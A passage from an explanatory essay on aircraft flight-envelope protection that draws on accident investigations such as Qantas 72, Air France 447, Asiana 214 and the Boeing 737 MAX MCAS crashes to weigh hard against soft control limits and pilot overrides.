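A shared cause also tends to make the errors agree. Two sensors that broke separately would probably show different angles, which the computers could detect. The Lufthansa sensors froze within about a minute of each other on a steady climb, at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, so their readings were close enough for the computers to accept them as the majority.

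The A320 that crashed off Perpignan in 2008 had the same kind of fault, but there it prevented a needed intervention instead of causing a false one, as it did after Bilbao. Flight Safety Foundation reports that water entered the sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight, and that sensors 1 and 2 froze in the cruise. When the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to test the protection, the frozen readings were too low to trigger it, and the aircraft stalled. Airbus's figure of less than one in a billion was for the A330 and A340 and came from failure analyses of the data units. Two such sensor faults on A320-family aircraft within six years suggest that such analyses can miss faults in the external sensors.

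A different kind of measurement could solve this problem, but more sensors of the same kind would not. In steady flight with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the aircraft's pitch minus the angle of its flight path. When the Lufthansa commander took over, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon. At about 430 knots, a descent of 4,000 feet a minute puts the flight path about 5.3 degrees below the horizon. The true angle of attack was therefore only about 2 degrees, well below the frozen vanes' reading of 4.5 degrees. The aircraft's gyroscopes and accelerometers do not depend on the vanes, so the computers had the information to make this comparison.

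The ATSB listed a check of angle of attack against pitch among the features that could have prevented or reduced the Qantas pitch-downs. It also cautioned that every added check makes the software more complex and can introduce new errors, as the 1991 repair had. Even an ordinary vote among sensors would have improved MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on one sensor at a time.

### Malaysia Airlines 124

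On August 1, 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet on its way from Perth to Kuala Lumpur. The crew's displays showed it approaching its maximum speed and its stall speed at the same time. The nose then pitched up. The aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet and slowed from 270 to 158 knots, setting off the stall warning and the stick shaker.

The 777 has one main air data inertial reference unit with spare parts inside it, including six accelerometers. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), one of these failed in June 2001 and began giving falsely high readings, so the unit stopped using it. When a second accelerometer failed during the 2005 flight, a software flaw made the unit use the first one again.

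On four occasions, two accelerometers had failed in other units of this type without producing false output, probably because a broken accelerometer usually reads zero. The airline had not broken any rule by leaving the unit in place for four years. The unit's designers had included the spare parts partly so that airlines could postpone repairs.

The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The automatic throttle added thrust in response to the apparent low speed, and the captain pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The nose rose again and the aircraft climbed another 2,000 feet. False acceleration data could still affect the aircraft in manual flight because the primary flight computers used it too. Those computers also compared it with data from a separate backup unit, and this comparison made the first pitch-up less severe.

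On the way back to Perth, the captain tried each of the two autopilots. Both times the aircraft banked right and pitched down, so the captain flew by hand and had no further difficulty controlling it.

Other automatic systems were harder to switch off. The captain pressed the disconnect switches for the automatic throttle, but the switches that arm it stayed on. The automatic throttle added thrust again at 3,000 feet on the approach, when the display once more showed a low speed. After landing, the crew could not release the automatic brakes by pressing the pedals and had to turn them off with a switch. Nobody was injured.

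In an emergency directive, the US regulator ordered operators of the Boeing 777 to replace the unit's software. *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control*, a page by the German research group RVS, quotes the directive.

| | Qantas 72 | Lufthansa 1829 | Malaysia Airlines 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A330 | A321 | 777 |
| False data | Angle of attack, one unit of three | Angle of attack, two sensors of three | Acceleration, from the one main unit |
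| Effect | Two sudden pitch-downs | Descent of about 4,000 ft | Steep climb, loss of 112 knots |
| Pilot's control of pitch | None for 1.8 s, then 2.8 s | Constant pull for most of an hour | Restored soon after the autopilot was off |
| People injured | At least 119 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison does not show that the 777's soft limits saved it. The captain's most important override was disconnecting the autopilot, which Airbus pilots can also do. The false data were accelerations, so they did not make the 777's stall protection push the nose down by mistake. If the angle-of-attack data were sound, an Airbus-style limit might have stopped the climb before the aircraft became so slow. The best evidence for soft limits from this flight is that the captain could hold the thrust levers at idle against a low-speed protection that was acting on false data.

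The two Airbus cases are more informative about overrides. On Qantas 72, each false command lasted about two seconds, so an override would have helped mainly between the two pitch-downs, if the crew had known what to switch off. On Lufthansa 1829, the false command lasted nearly an hour, and the pilots worked out early that their speed was normal. An override is most likely to help when a fault lasts long enough to diagnose and the pilots' other instruments are still reliable.

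### The 2025 recall of A320 software

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising, without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to the hospital. On November 28, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. It asked airlines to change the software or hardware of the elevator and aileron computers on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, and EASA made the work mandatory in an emergency directive. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, and by December 1 fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

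EASA's directive stated that the autopilot had stayed engaged and that the aircraft lost height only briefly. Based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, it named a malfunction of one of these computers as a possible contributing factor. Airbus and EASA attributed the descent to corrupted data inside a computer that commands the elevators, not to envelope protection. The Qantas and Lufthansa computers, by contrast, had processed false angles from outside.

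But the same computers apply the A320's hard limits. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the structure. A load-factor limit may not protect against a fault in the computer that enforces it.

Radiation may also have triggered the data spikes on Qantas 72. The ATSB considered whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip in the data unit, but did not have enough evidence to decide. The unit lacked the error-correcting memory fitted to units made after 2002. At the time of the accident, no specific certification rule required manufacturers to protect aircraft electronics against such particles.

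An Air India A320 that dropped about 300 feet on August 4, 2026, seems to be a different kind of case. Gulf Times' *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls, Airbus analysis shows* (2026) reports that all three hydraulic systems registered a brief loss of pressure, and that Airbus had not yet established why.

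## Loss of airspeed without a hard limit: Air France 447, AirAsia 8501 and Asiana 214

Bad sensor data, which made the Qantas and Lufthansa protections act when nothing was wrong, can also switch a protection off. In 2009, ice in the speed probes of an Air France A330 caused it to lose its hard limit on angle of attack, and its pilots stalled it about a minute later. An AirAsia A320 lost the same limit in 2014, apparently because its crew cut the power to two computers. The Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had only soft limits, and the function that should have added thrust at low speed was inactive.

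### Air France 447, 2009

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots to cross a belt of equatorial storms at 35,000 feet. The less experienced of the two was flying.

An airliner works out its airspeed partly from pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked Air France 447's probes at about 2:10. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not slowed down. The computers treat a drop of more than 30 knots in one second as a fault, so they changed to alternate law.

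The aircraft was still flying normally, and the pilot needed only small inputs to keep the wings level. Instead, the pilot pulled back sharply.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, followed by automatic thrust. The pilot flying takes over and pulls back; the stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds and calls out alternate law. |
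| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is above 37,000 feet and climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling. |
| Soon after 2:11 | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet, with an angle of attack of 16 degrees. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The stall warning stops, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees. |
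| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The stall warning returns. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, descending at 10,900 feet a minute with its nose 16 degrees up. |

A climb of 3,000 feet was enough to cause a stall because the aircraft gained the height mostly by losing speed. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, an A330's true airspeed is about 461 knots. If thrust only balances drag, gaining a height *h* reduces the true airspeed from *V* to √(*V*² − 2*gh*), or about 380 knots in this case. At that lower speed and in the thinner air at 38,000 feet, the wing would produce about 40% less lift at the same angle of attack. The angle has to increase to make up the difference, and in cruise it is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning.

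The stall warning then became misleading. The angle-of-attack vanes need a reasonable airflow to work, so the computers reject their readings when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots. Without those readings the warning stops, and it therefore went silent when the stall was deepest. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling back, which silenced it. The BEA thought it was probably already too late to recover by then.

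### Why the crew did not recognize the stall

The investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. The procedure for this was to set a known pitch and thrust, but neither co-pilot called for it.

The displays did not help the pilots. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the screen listed only the consequences. It also showed a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have led the pilot flying to fear going too fast. About 50 seconds after the continuous stall warning began, he reduced thrust to idle and then tried to extend the speedbrakes. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and came back several times. When the stall warning started, the bars were guiding the pilot toward a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. An altitude alert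 had been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected.

The co-pilots' training had not prepared them either. They had practiced stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Neither had practiced flying by hand or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

Losing the protection made the stall harder to recognize. The pilot flying may not have registered the change to alternate law, and the BEA suggested that this pilot may have shared a "common belief that the aeroplane could not stall". If so, a stall warning would have seemed like another fault.

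The second concerns the feel of the controls. Airbus's control law lacks speed stability, and with the protections gone, nothing made up for that. Flight 447 could have slowed into a stall with the stick in neutral, so the pilots could not feel the loss of speed through the stick.

The BEA also compared 17 similar losses of airspeed readings. Crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many of those who heard the stall warning considered it inconsistent with the situation. Disbelief of the warning on Flight 447 was therefore fairly ordinary, but the long pull on the stick was unusual, since earlier crews had not strayed far from their flight paths. The investigators could offer only possible explanations for the pull, including stress, concentration on keeping the wings level, and a wish to climb out of the cloud.

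### AirAsia 8501 and the Perpignan test flight

AirAsia Flight 8501 stalled without any fault in its speed probes. On December 28, 2014, the A320 was cruising at 32,000 feet from Surabaya to Singapore with 162 people on board. A cracked solder joint in the system that limits rudder movement kept triggering a caution message. The crew followed the published procedure the first three times. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that after the fourth message, the crew probably pulled the circuit breakers of the two flight augmentation computers, which help control the rudder. The captain had seen a technician do this on the ground a few days earlier, but the in-flight procedure did not include it.

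This disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into alternate law. The rudder moved slightly, and the aircraft began to roll left. Nobody touched the sidesticks for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft had banked 54 degrees. The co-pilot then pulled back and kept pulling as the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Java Sea, killing everyone on board.

By using the circuit breakers, the crew had unintentionally overridden the protections. With a switch labeled as removing them, the crew would at least have known what they were giving up.

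During part of the stall on AirAsia 8501, the captain pushed forward while the co-pilot pulled back. Airbus sidesticks do not move together, and the computers add the two pilots' inputs unless one of them holds down a priority button. On Flight 447, too, the second co-pilot could not easily see that the first was pulling back. Linked control columns, like those on a Boeing 777, would have made the pulling obvious to the other pilot on both flights. The unlinked sidesticks may therefore be responsible for some of what critics blame on hard limits.

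The crash of an A320 off Perpignan on November 27, 2008, which killed all seven people on board, is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The crew slowed down at about 3,000 feet, much lower than the test required, to watch the angle-of-attack limit activate, but the frozen vanes prevented it from activating. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim moved the stabilizer fully nose-up.

When the stall warning sounded at 99 knots, the captain added full thrust and pushed the sidestick forward. But the computers soon switched to direct law, which does not adjust the trim automatically, so the stabilizer stayed nose-up. Under full thrust, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft went out of control. Unlike the Air France and AirAsia pilots, who had messages on their screens about alternate law, the Perpignan crew had no message before the stall that their protection had failed. They are unlikely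 to have flown so slowly at that height unless they expected it to work.

### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, and the crew were flying the approach visually.

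The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. At about 1,600 feet the aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode that began a climb toward the altitude set in case the landing had to be abandoned. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into "hold", a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not advance them if airspeed falls too low.

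The target speed was 137 knots. The following times and speeds, from the NTSB's investigation, are approximate.

| Time before impact | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 s | 500 ft | 135 knots | Thrust at idle |
| 16 s | 200 ft | 120 knots | Thrust still at idle |
| 11 s | | | Low-speed alert, four chimes |
| 8 s | 125 ft | 112 knots | Crew begin to add thrust |
| 4 s | | | Stick shaker |
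| 3 s | | 103 knots | Lowest speed |

The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, failing to monitor the speed, and abandoning the landing too late. It added that the automatic systems were complicated, and that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained them well enough. During certification of the 787, which has a similar automatic throttle, an FAA test pilot had already objected to the lack of low-speed protection in hold mode.

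An Airbus limit on angle of attack would have kept Asiana 214's wing from stalling, but the 777 also needed more thrust to reach the runway, so the limit alone would not have saved it. At Habsheim, the same limit kept an A320 under control, but the aircraft still hit the trees.

Alpha-floor, which adds full thrust, is the more relevant Airbus function. The 777's landing reference speed was about 132 knots, or 1.23 times its stall speed, so it would have stalled at about 107 knots. If alpha-floor had acted at about 115 knots, it would have added thrust roughly ten seconds before impact, when the aircraft was only a little above 100 feet, the height at which Airbus disables the function on landing. The engines would have started to accelerate two or three seconds earlier than they did. That might have been enough to clear the seawall, but the margin is very small.

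An earlier accident suggests that it could also have been too late. In 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 descended toward Bangalore with its automatic thrust in a mode that held the engines at idle. Alpha-floor activated, but the engines did not accelerate in time. The aircraft hit the ground short of the runway, and 92 of the 146 people on board died.

Boeing's own soft protection would probably have done better if it had been available. The NTSB estimated that an automatic throttle that could activate in hold mode would have added thrust about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident. That is about twice as long before impact as the alpha-floor estimate, because the 777's function responds at a higher speed. Asiana 214 is therefore good evidence for making automatic thrust work in every mode, but not for denying pilots an override.

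### Do hard limits make pilots dependent?

Critics of hard limits argue that pilots who trust a limit lose the habit of watching for the danger it prevents, so they do worse than other pilots when it fails. The Air France report gives this argument some support. It mentions the belief that the aircraft could not stall, and says that the co-pilots' simulator exercises had emphasized how the protections work in normal law. It adds that training did not make up for pilots' lack of experience on conventional aircraft. The crew at Perpignan plainly depended on the limit, because they had planned a maneuver that assumed it would work.

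But pilots have made the same mistakes in aircraft without hard limits. In 1974 a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727, which had no flight control computers to prevent a stall, took off from New York with its pitot heaters off. Ice blocked the probes, and the indicated airspeed rose falsely as the aircraft climbed. The three crew members thought they were going too fast, so they raised the nose, and they mistook the stick shaker for high-speed buffeting. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all three.

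In February 2009, less than four months before the Air France crash, the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo pulled back when the stick shaker went off, and kept pulling against the stick pusher. The crash killed 50 people, one of them on the ground. The aircraft had conventional controls and the captain had to pull hard to hold it in the stall, which shows that even strong physical cues do not always make a pilot stop pulling.

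Pilots of every make of aircraft also lack practice at high altitude. In *Totally Relevant*, a Flight Safety Foundation article (Rosenkrans, 2015), Airbus test pilot Larry Rockliff said that airline pilots typically spend 90% of their time above about 25,000 feet, and that hundreds of thousands of them had never switched the autopilot off there. ICAO's *Airplane Upset Prevention and Recovery Training Aid* (2017), which five manufacturers including Airbus and Boeing helped to write, warns that confidence in automatic flight has led to complacency in some cases, and that pilots used to low altitudes tend to move the controls too much at high altitude, as the Air France pilot did. Better evidence that hard limits add to this problem would require comparing pilots of protected and conventional aircraft in the same emergency.

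A simple model shows how much harm dependence on the limit would have to do to outweigh the limit's benefit. Let *d* be the share of dangerous low-speed encounters in which the limit has already stopped working, and *k* the factor by which dependence multiplies a crew's chance of crashing in such an encounter. If the limit prevents an accident in all the others, a protected fleet has *d* × *k* times as many of these accidents as an unprotected one, so the limit does more harm than good only if *k* is greater than 1/*d*.

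The ice on Flight 447 created the emergency and removed the limit at the same time, so *d* is much larger than the share of flights without protection. If *d* were one in five, dependence would cancel the benefit of the limits by making crews five times worse, whereas if aircraft lost their limits at random on one flight in 10,000, crews would have to become 10,000 times worse. Nobody has measured *d* or *k*. Crews lose control of Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft less often than older designs, which suggests that *d* × *k* is less than 1, although newer aircraft have other advantages.

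The argument gives little support to soft limits, because Asiana's crew relied on an automatic throttle that they could override at any time. It is more convincing as a criticism of training and displays, and it supports telling pilots clearly when a protection is lost and giving them practice flying without it.

### Training, backup speed and stronger automation

The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practice flying by hand near a stall, including at high altitude, and in every control law. It also wanted training exercises that surprise them. It asked regulators to consider an angle-of-attack display, a visual stall warning, and a stall warning that keeps working at very low measured speeds.

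Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed in the summer of 2009 and sped up its replacement of the pitot probes. It had modified its first aircraft on May 30, two days before Flight 447 crashed. European regulators had known about icing in the probes but had not made the replacement mandatory.

The US Congress had already required the FAA to act on stall training after the Colgan crash. The manufacturers' later guidance emphasizes noticing a problem early, and Rockliff wanted pilots to recover at the first sign of a stall without waiting to confirm it. He had flown dozens of real stalls in an A320 and an A340, and found that the shaking in their simulators felt different, more like turbulence. Simulators also can't reproduce the g-forces a pilot feels. Rosenkrans reports that Rockliff still thought existing simulators could provide at least 85% of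 the useful training.

Airbus has also made its aircraft less likely to leave pilots without speed data. Since 2021, it has offered a digital backup speed on all its airliners that does not need pitot probes. According to Airbus, the system can calculate speed from the angle of attack, weight and load factor. The principle is the lift equation:

*V* = √[2*nW* / (ρ₀ × *S* × *C*L)]

Here *n* is the load factor, *W* the weight, ρ₀ the density of air at sea level, *S* the wing area and *C*L the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack. The result is roughly the airspeed a pilot normally sees.

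A backup of this kind would have suited Flight 447, whose vanes were working, but it would be much less useful if the vanes froze. According to the BEA, each degree of angle of attack corresponds to a change in speed of about 25 knots in cruise and 5 knots on approach. The frozen vanes on the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao read about 2.5 degrees too high, so a speed calculated from them could have been some 60 knots too low. Pilots who believed it might have pushed the nose down unnecessarily.

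Another change lets the autopilot stay engaged through certain sensor failures. The A350 was the first Airbus with this ability, and since 2020 the company has been adding it to the A320 and A330. In a case like Flight 447, the pilots might have been able to work out the problem while the autopilot held the aircraft level.

These upgrades, and the extra protections that Airbus now keeps in alternate law, should reduce *d*, the share of emergencies that crews face without a limit. They may also increase *k*, because pilots will get even less experience of flying without automatic help. Simulator training therefore becomes more important as the automation improves, even though pilots will need the skills it teaches less often.

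### The Paris trial

The legal dispute over Flight 447 has lasted longer than the technical one. In April 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the 2023 judges found some careless errors but no indisputable causal link to the crash.

The Paris appeal court reversed that decision on May 21, 2026, after an eight-week trial the previous year. It convicted both companies and fined each the maximum, €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible".

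Prosecutors focused on poor training and a failure to follow up on earlier speed sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The verdict is therefore not a judgment on hard limits. Analysts did not expect it to change regulators' views of the crash. The BEA had concentrated more on the pilots' actions, although its purpose was to improve safety, not to assign blame.

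The judgment bears on Billings's principle that whoever is responsible for a flight must have the authority to control it. The pilots of Flight 447 had that authority, since no limit on angle of attack stopped them from pulling back on the stick or would have stopped them from recovering. The court nevertheless put all the responsibility on the companies that had built the aircraft and trained its crew. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court.

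## The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in a field near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Both aircraft were almost new Boeing 737 MAXs, and all 346 people on board died. On each flight, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots were allowed to overrule the system and could turn it off with two switches beside the thrust levers. The Lion Air crew never used the switches, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew used them too late.

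### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher up. At high angles of attack, air flowing around the engine casings produces lift ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, which tends to raise the nose. The pilot then needs less force to raise it further, and certification rules do not allow the controls to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also had a second reason to correct this, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, because it wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training.

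Changes to the aircraft's shape were not enough, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed a high angle of attack while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer to lower the nose. The pilot then had to pull harder to keep raising the nose.

MCAS therefore had the purpose of a soft limit, but it did more than resist the pilot. It moved the largest control surface on the tail without pilot input, and a faulty sensor reading could make it do so when the aircraft was flying normally. It was not a hard limit either, because pilots could trim against it or cut its power.

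MCAS took the angle of attack from one sensor per flight, alternating between the left and the right, and did not compare the two. Pilots trim a 737 with electric switches on the control wheel, and using these switches interrupted MCAS but also reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back cuts off any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active. In an outside analysis, *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair*, Bergstra and Burgess (2019) note that pilots of the previous model could stop a runaway stabilizer with the column, although the manual's procedure was to use the cutoff switches. On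 the MAX, only the switches worked, and nobody retrained pilots who were used to using the column.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. In March 2016, after flight tests, it extended the system to lower Mach numbers and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has to move further at lower speeds to have the same effect. The limit at high Mach numbers stayed at about 0.65 degrees. The stabilizer can move 4.2 degrees nose-down from its neutral position. Raising the limit to 2.5 degrees reduced the number of uncorrected activations needed to move it that far from seven to two.

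Mach number is also a poor guide to the force on the tail at low altitude. An aircraft cruising at Mach 0.78 at 35,000 feet has an indicated airspeed of about 265 knots, while one flying at 300 knots at 5,000 feet is below Mach 0.5. MCAS could therefore move the stabilizer up to almost four times as far shortly after takeoff as in fast cruise, even though the air was pressing harder on it.

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "Major", a category for failures that reduce control or increase the crew's workload. A Major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A "Hazardous" rating would have required Boeing to trace the failure's possible causes and show that it would happen no more than once in 10 million hours. Boeing kept the Major rating after it raised the limit. KNKT's report is inconsistent about how Boeing tested the change. According to one passage, Boeing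 tried the full low-speed movement in a simulator and rated it "Minor", but according to others, no simulator test reached 2.5 degrees.

Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger limit but did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, so the agency's flight-control specialists may not have known about it. Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it worked in the background and crews would not normally encounter it, and the FAA agreed.

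### What Boeing expected pilots to do

Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a failure within three seconds. Boeing expected them to notice the stabilizer moving, hold the nose up with the control column and use trim to relieve the force on the column. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow a memorized procedure.

In three seconds, MCAS moves the stabilizer about 0.8 degrees, a third of its movement in a full activation. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed readings that a faulty sensor would also cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to fully correct the trim each time.

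The pilots who later faced the fault pulled back on the control column within about three seconds but were slower to trim. The captain of Lion Air 610 used the trim switches only after 10 seconds in the first activation and 8 in the second. Working out what was wrong took much longer, as a flight the evening before the accident had shown.

### The flight the night before

On October 28, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a US repair company had miscalibrated it. Investigators could not confirm that the mechanics had tested it properly.

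The aircraft then left for Jakarta with 182 passengers. The captain's stick shaker started at liftoff and continued until the aircraft landed 96 minutes later. The captain, who knew about the new sensor, gave control to the first officer, then compared both displays with the standby instruments and found that the one on the captain's side was wrong. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold.

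The captain saw that the stabilizer was moving by itself and turned off its motor with the cutoff switches. A few minutes later the captain turned the motor back on, but the nose-down trim returned, so the captain switched the motor off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. It had taken them 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to find the solution.

This crew had some advantages over the one that flew the aircraft next. The captain had talked to the mechanic about the sensor, and a third pilot was there to help. The captain had also handed over the flying early, which left time to think.

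The captain's log entry did not mention the stick shaker or the cutoff switches. The MAX was supposed to warn crews when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error limited the alert to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had found the error, decided it was not a safety problem, and planned to fix it in 2020. Bergstra and Burgess point out that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might not have known what to do about the alert. But KNKT thought the crew would have logged the alert and the mechanics would then have found the bad sensor.

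### Lion Air 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with the same fault and 189 people on board. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew extended the flaps again at the captain's request, which disabled MCAS for nearly three minutes. This was another way to override MCAS, but the pilots did not know it. They then raised the flaps, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS started again as soon as the flaps were fully up.

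Over the next five minutes the captain countered 21 activations, interrupting most of them after a few seconds and then trimming for about as long or longer. The trim switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so a pilot had to trim for about a third longer than MCAS had run to undo its movement. In one activation, MCAS moved the stabilizer about 1.5 degrees in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to move it back by 1.6.

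Meanwhile the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it. Air traffic controllers, who did not know it was an emergency, gave the crew eight heading changes. The captain then asked the first officer to take over but did not mention how much trimming the aircraft needed. The stabilizer was then at 5.4 units. One unit is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

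| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS, nose down | First officer's trim, nose up | Lowest stabilizer position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | not given |
| 39 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 11 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

In those four activations, MCAS ran for 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed for 10. The pull on the column peaked at 103 pounds, above the 75-pound certification limit, and the aircraft still dived at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

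Trimming briefly was worse than not trimming, because MCAS reset only when a pilot used the trim switches. If the first officer had left them alone, MCAS would have stopped after one activation. A pilot who did not know about MCAS had no reason to suspect this.

### Ethiopian 302

A week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin explaining that a bad angle-of-attack sensor could cause unwanted nose-down trim. Boeing told pilots to treat this as a runaway stabilizer and added that they could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before operating the cutoff switches. The Ethiopian crew therefore had a published procedure for the fault.

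Flight 302 took off at 8:38 a.m. local time. According to the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees just after liftoff, while the right one showed about 15. The stick shaker started. The crew engaged the autopilot and raised the flaps, but the autopilot disconnected after about half a minute. MCAS then ran for nine seconds, and the captain had to pull with more than 90 pounds of force.

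After a second activation, the first officer suggested using the cutoff switches, and the captain agreed. This was no more than 40 seconds after the first activation, about five times faster than the crew from Denpasar. The third MCAS command then did not move the stabilizer. But the stabilizer was still at about 2.3 units or lower, compared with 5.6 at takeoff. Either switch stopped the motor completely, so turning off MCAS had also disabled the pilots' own electric trim.

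That left the trim wheel, which turns the stabilizer mechanically. The first officer tried it for about five seconds and reported that it was not working.

The trim wheel probably still worked but was too hard to turn. When a pilot pulls hard on the column, the elevators put a load on the stabilizer and the screw that moves it, and that load grows with the square of the speed. The engines had stayed near takeoff thrust, and the overspeed warning was sounding. At 340 knots, roughly the speed at which that warning starts, the load for a given elevator position is about 1.85 times what it would be at 250 knots. Letting go of the column would have made the wheel easier to turn, but it would also have let the nose drop when the aircraft had little height to spare. Bergstra and Burgess add that the MAX's wheel is slightly smaller than the previous model's, so a pilot has to push harder to apply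 the same torque.

Both pilots pulled on the column for about another minute and a half. The recorder then shows electric trim commands from the crew, which it can register only when both cutoff switches are in the normal position. The crew must have turned the motor back on, presumably to regain electric trim, but they used it only briefly. Five seconds after they released the trim switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. A pull of up to 110 pounds could not keep the nose up, and the aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later at about 500 knots.

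### Formal and usable overrides

The MAX's pilots could interrupt, reverse or switch off MCAS, so they formally had more authority over it than Airbus pilots have over alpha-max. But a crew can use an override only if they know that something needs overriding, can work out what it is in time, and are strong enough to undo what it has already done. The Lion Air 610 crew did not know that MCAS existed and never identified its effect as a runaway stabilizer. The Ethiopian crew identified it in less than a minute, but then could not turn the trim wheel they needed to correct it.

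The three conditions also affect each other. The longer a crew takes to diagnose the problem, the further the stabilizer moves and the faster a diving aircraft flies. Both increase the strength the crew needs, so an override that works in the first 10 seconds may not work after a minute.

In the rule for deciding whether to allow an override, *r* is the chance that the operator cancels an unneeded action. Boeing's assessment in effect assumed that *r* was 1. KNKT notes that the standard method leaves human error out of the probabilities, even when the design relies on the crew to contain a failure.

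In 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing recorded 25 stick shaker activations on 737s, mostly from angle-of-attack faults, or about one in 10 million hours. By a rough calculation, if each such fault also triggered MCAS, crews would have to save the aircraft 99 times out of 100 to keep crashes down to one in a billion hours, the usual standard for a catastrophic failure. Only one of the three crews described here saved the aircraft. Three cases are too few to estimate *r*, but if *r* were 99%, the chance that two or more of three crews would fail is about 1 in 3,000.

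### Design or crew?

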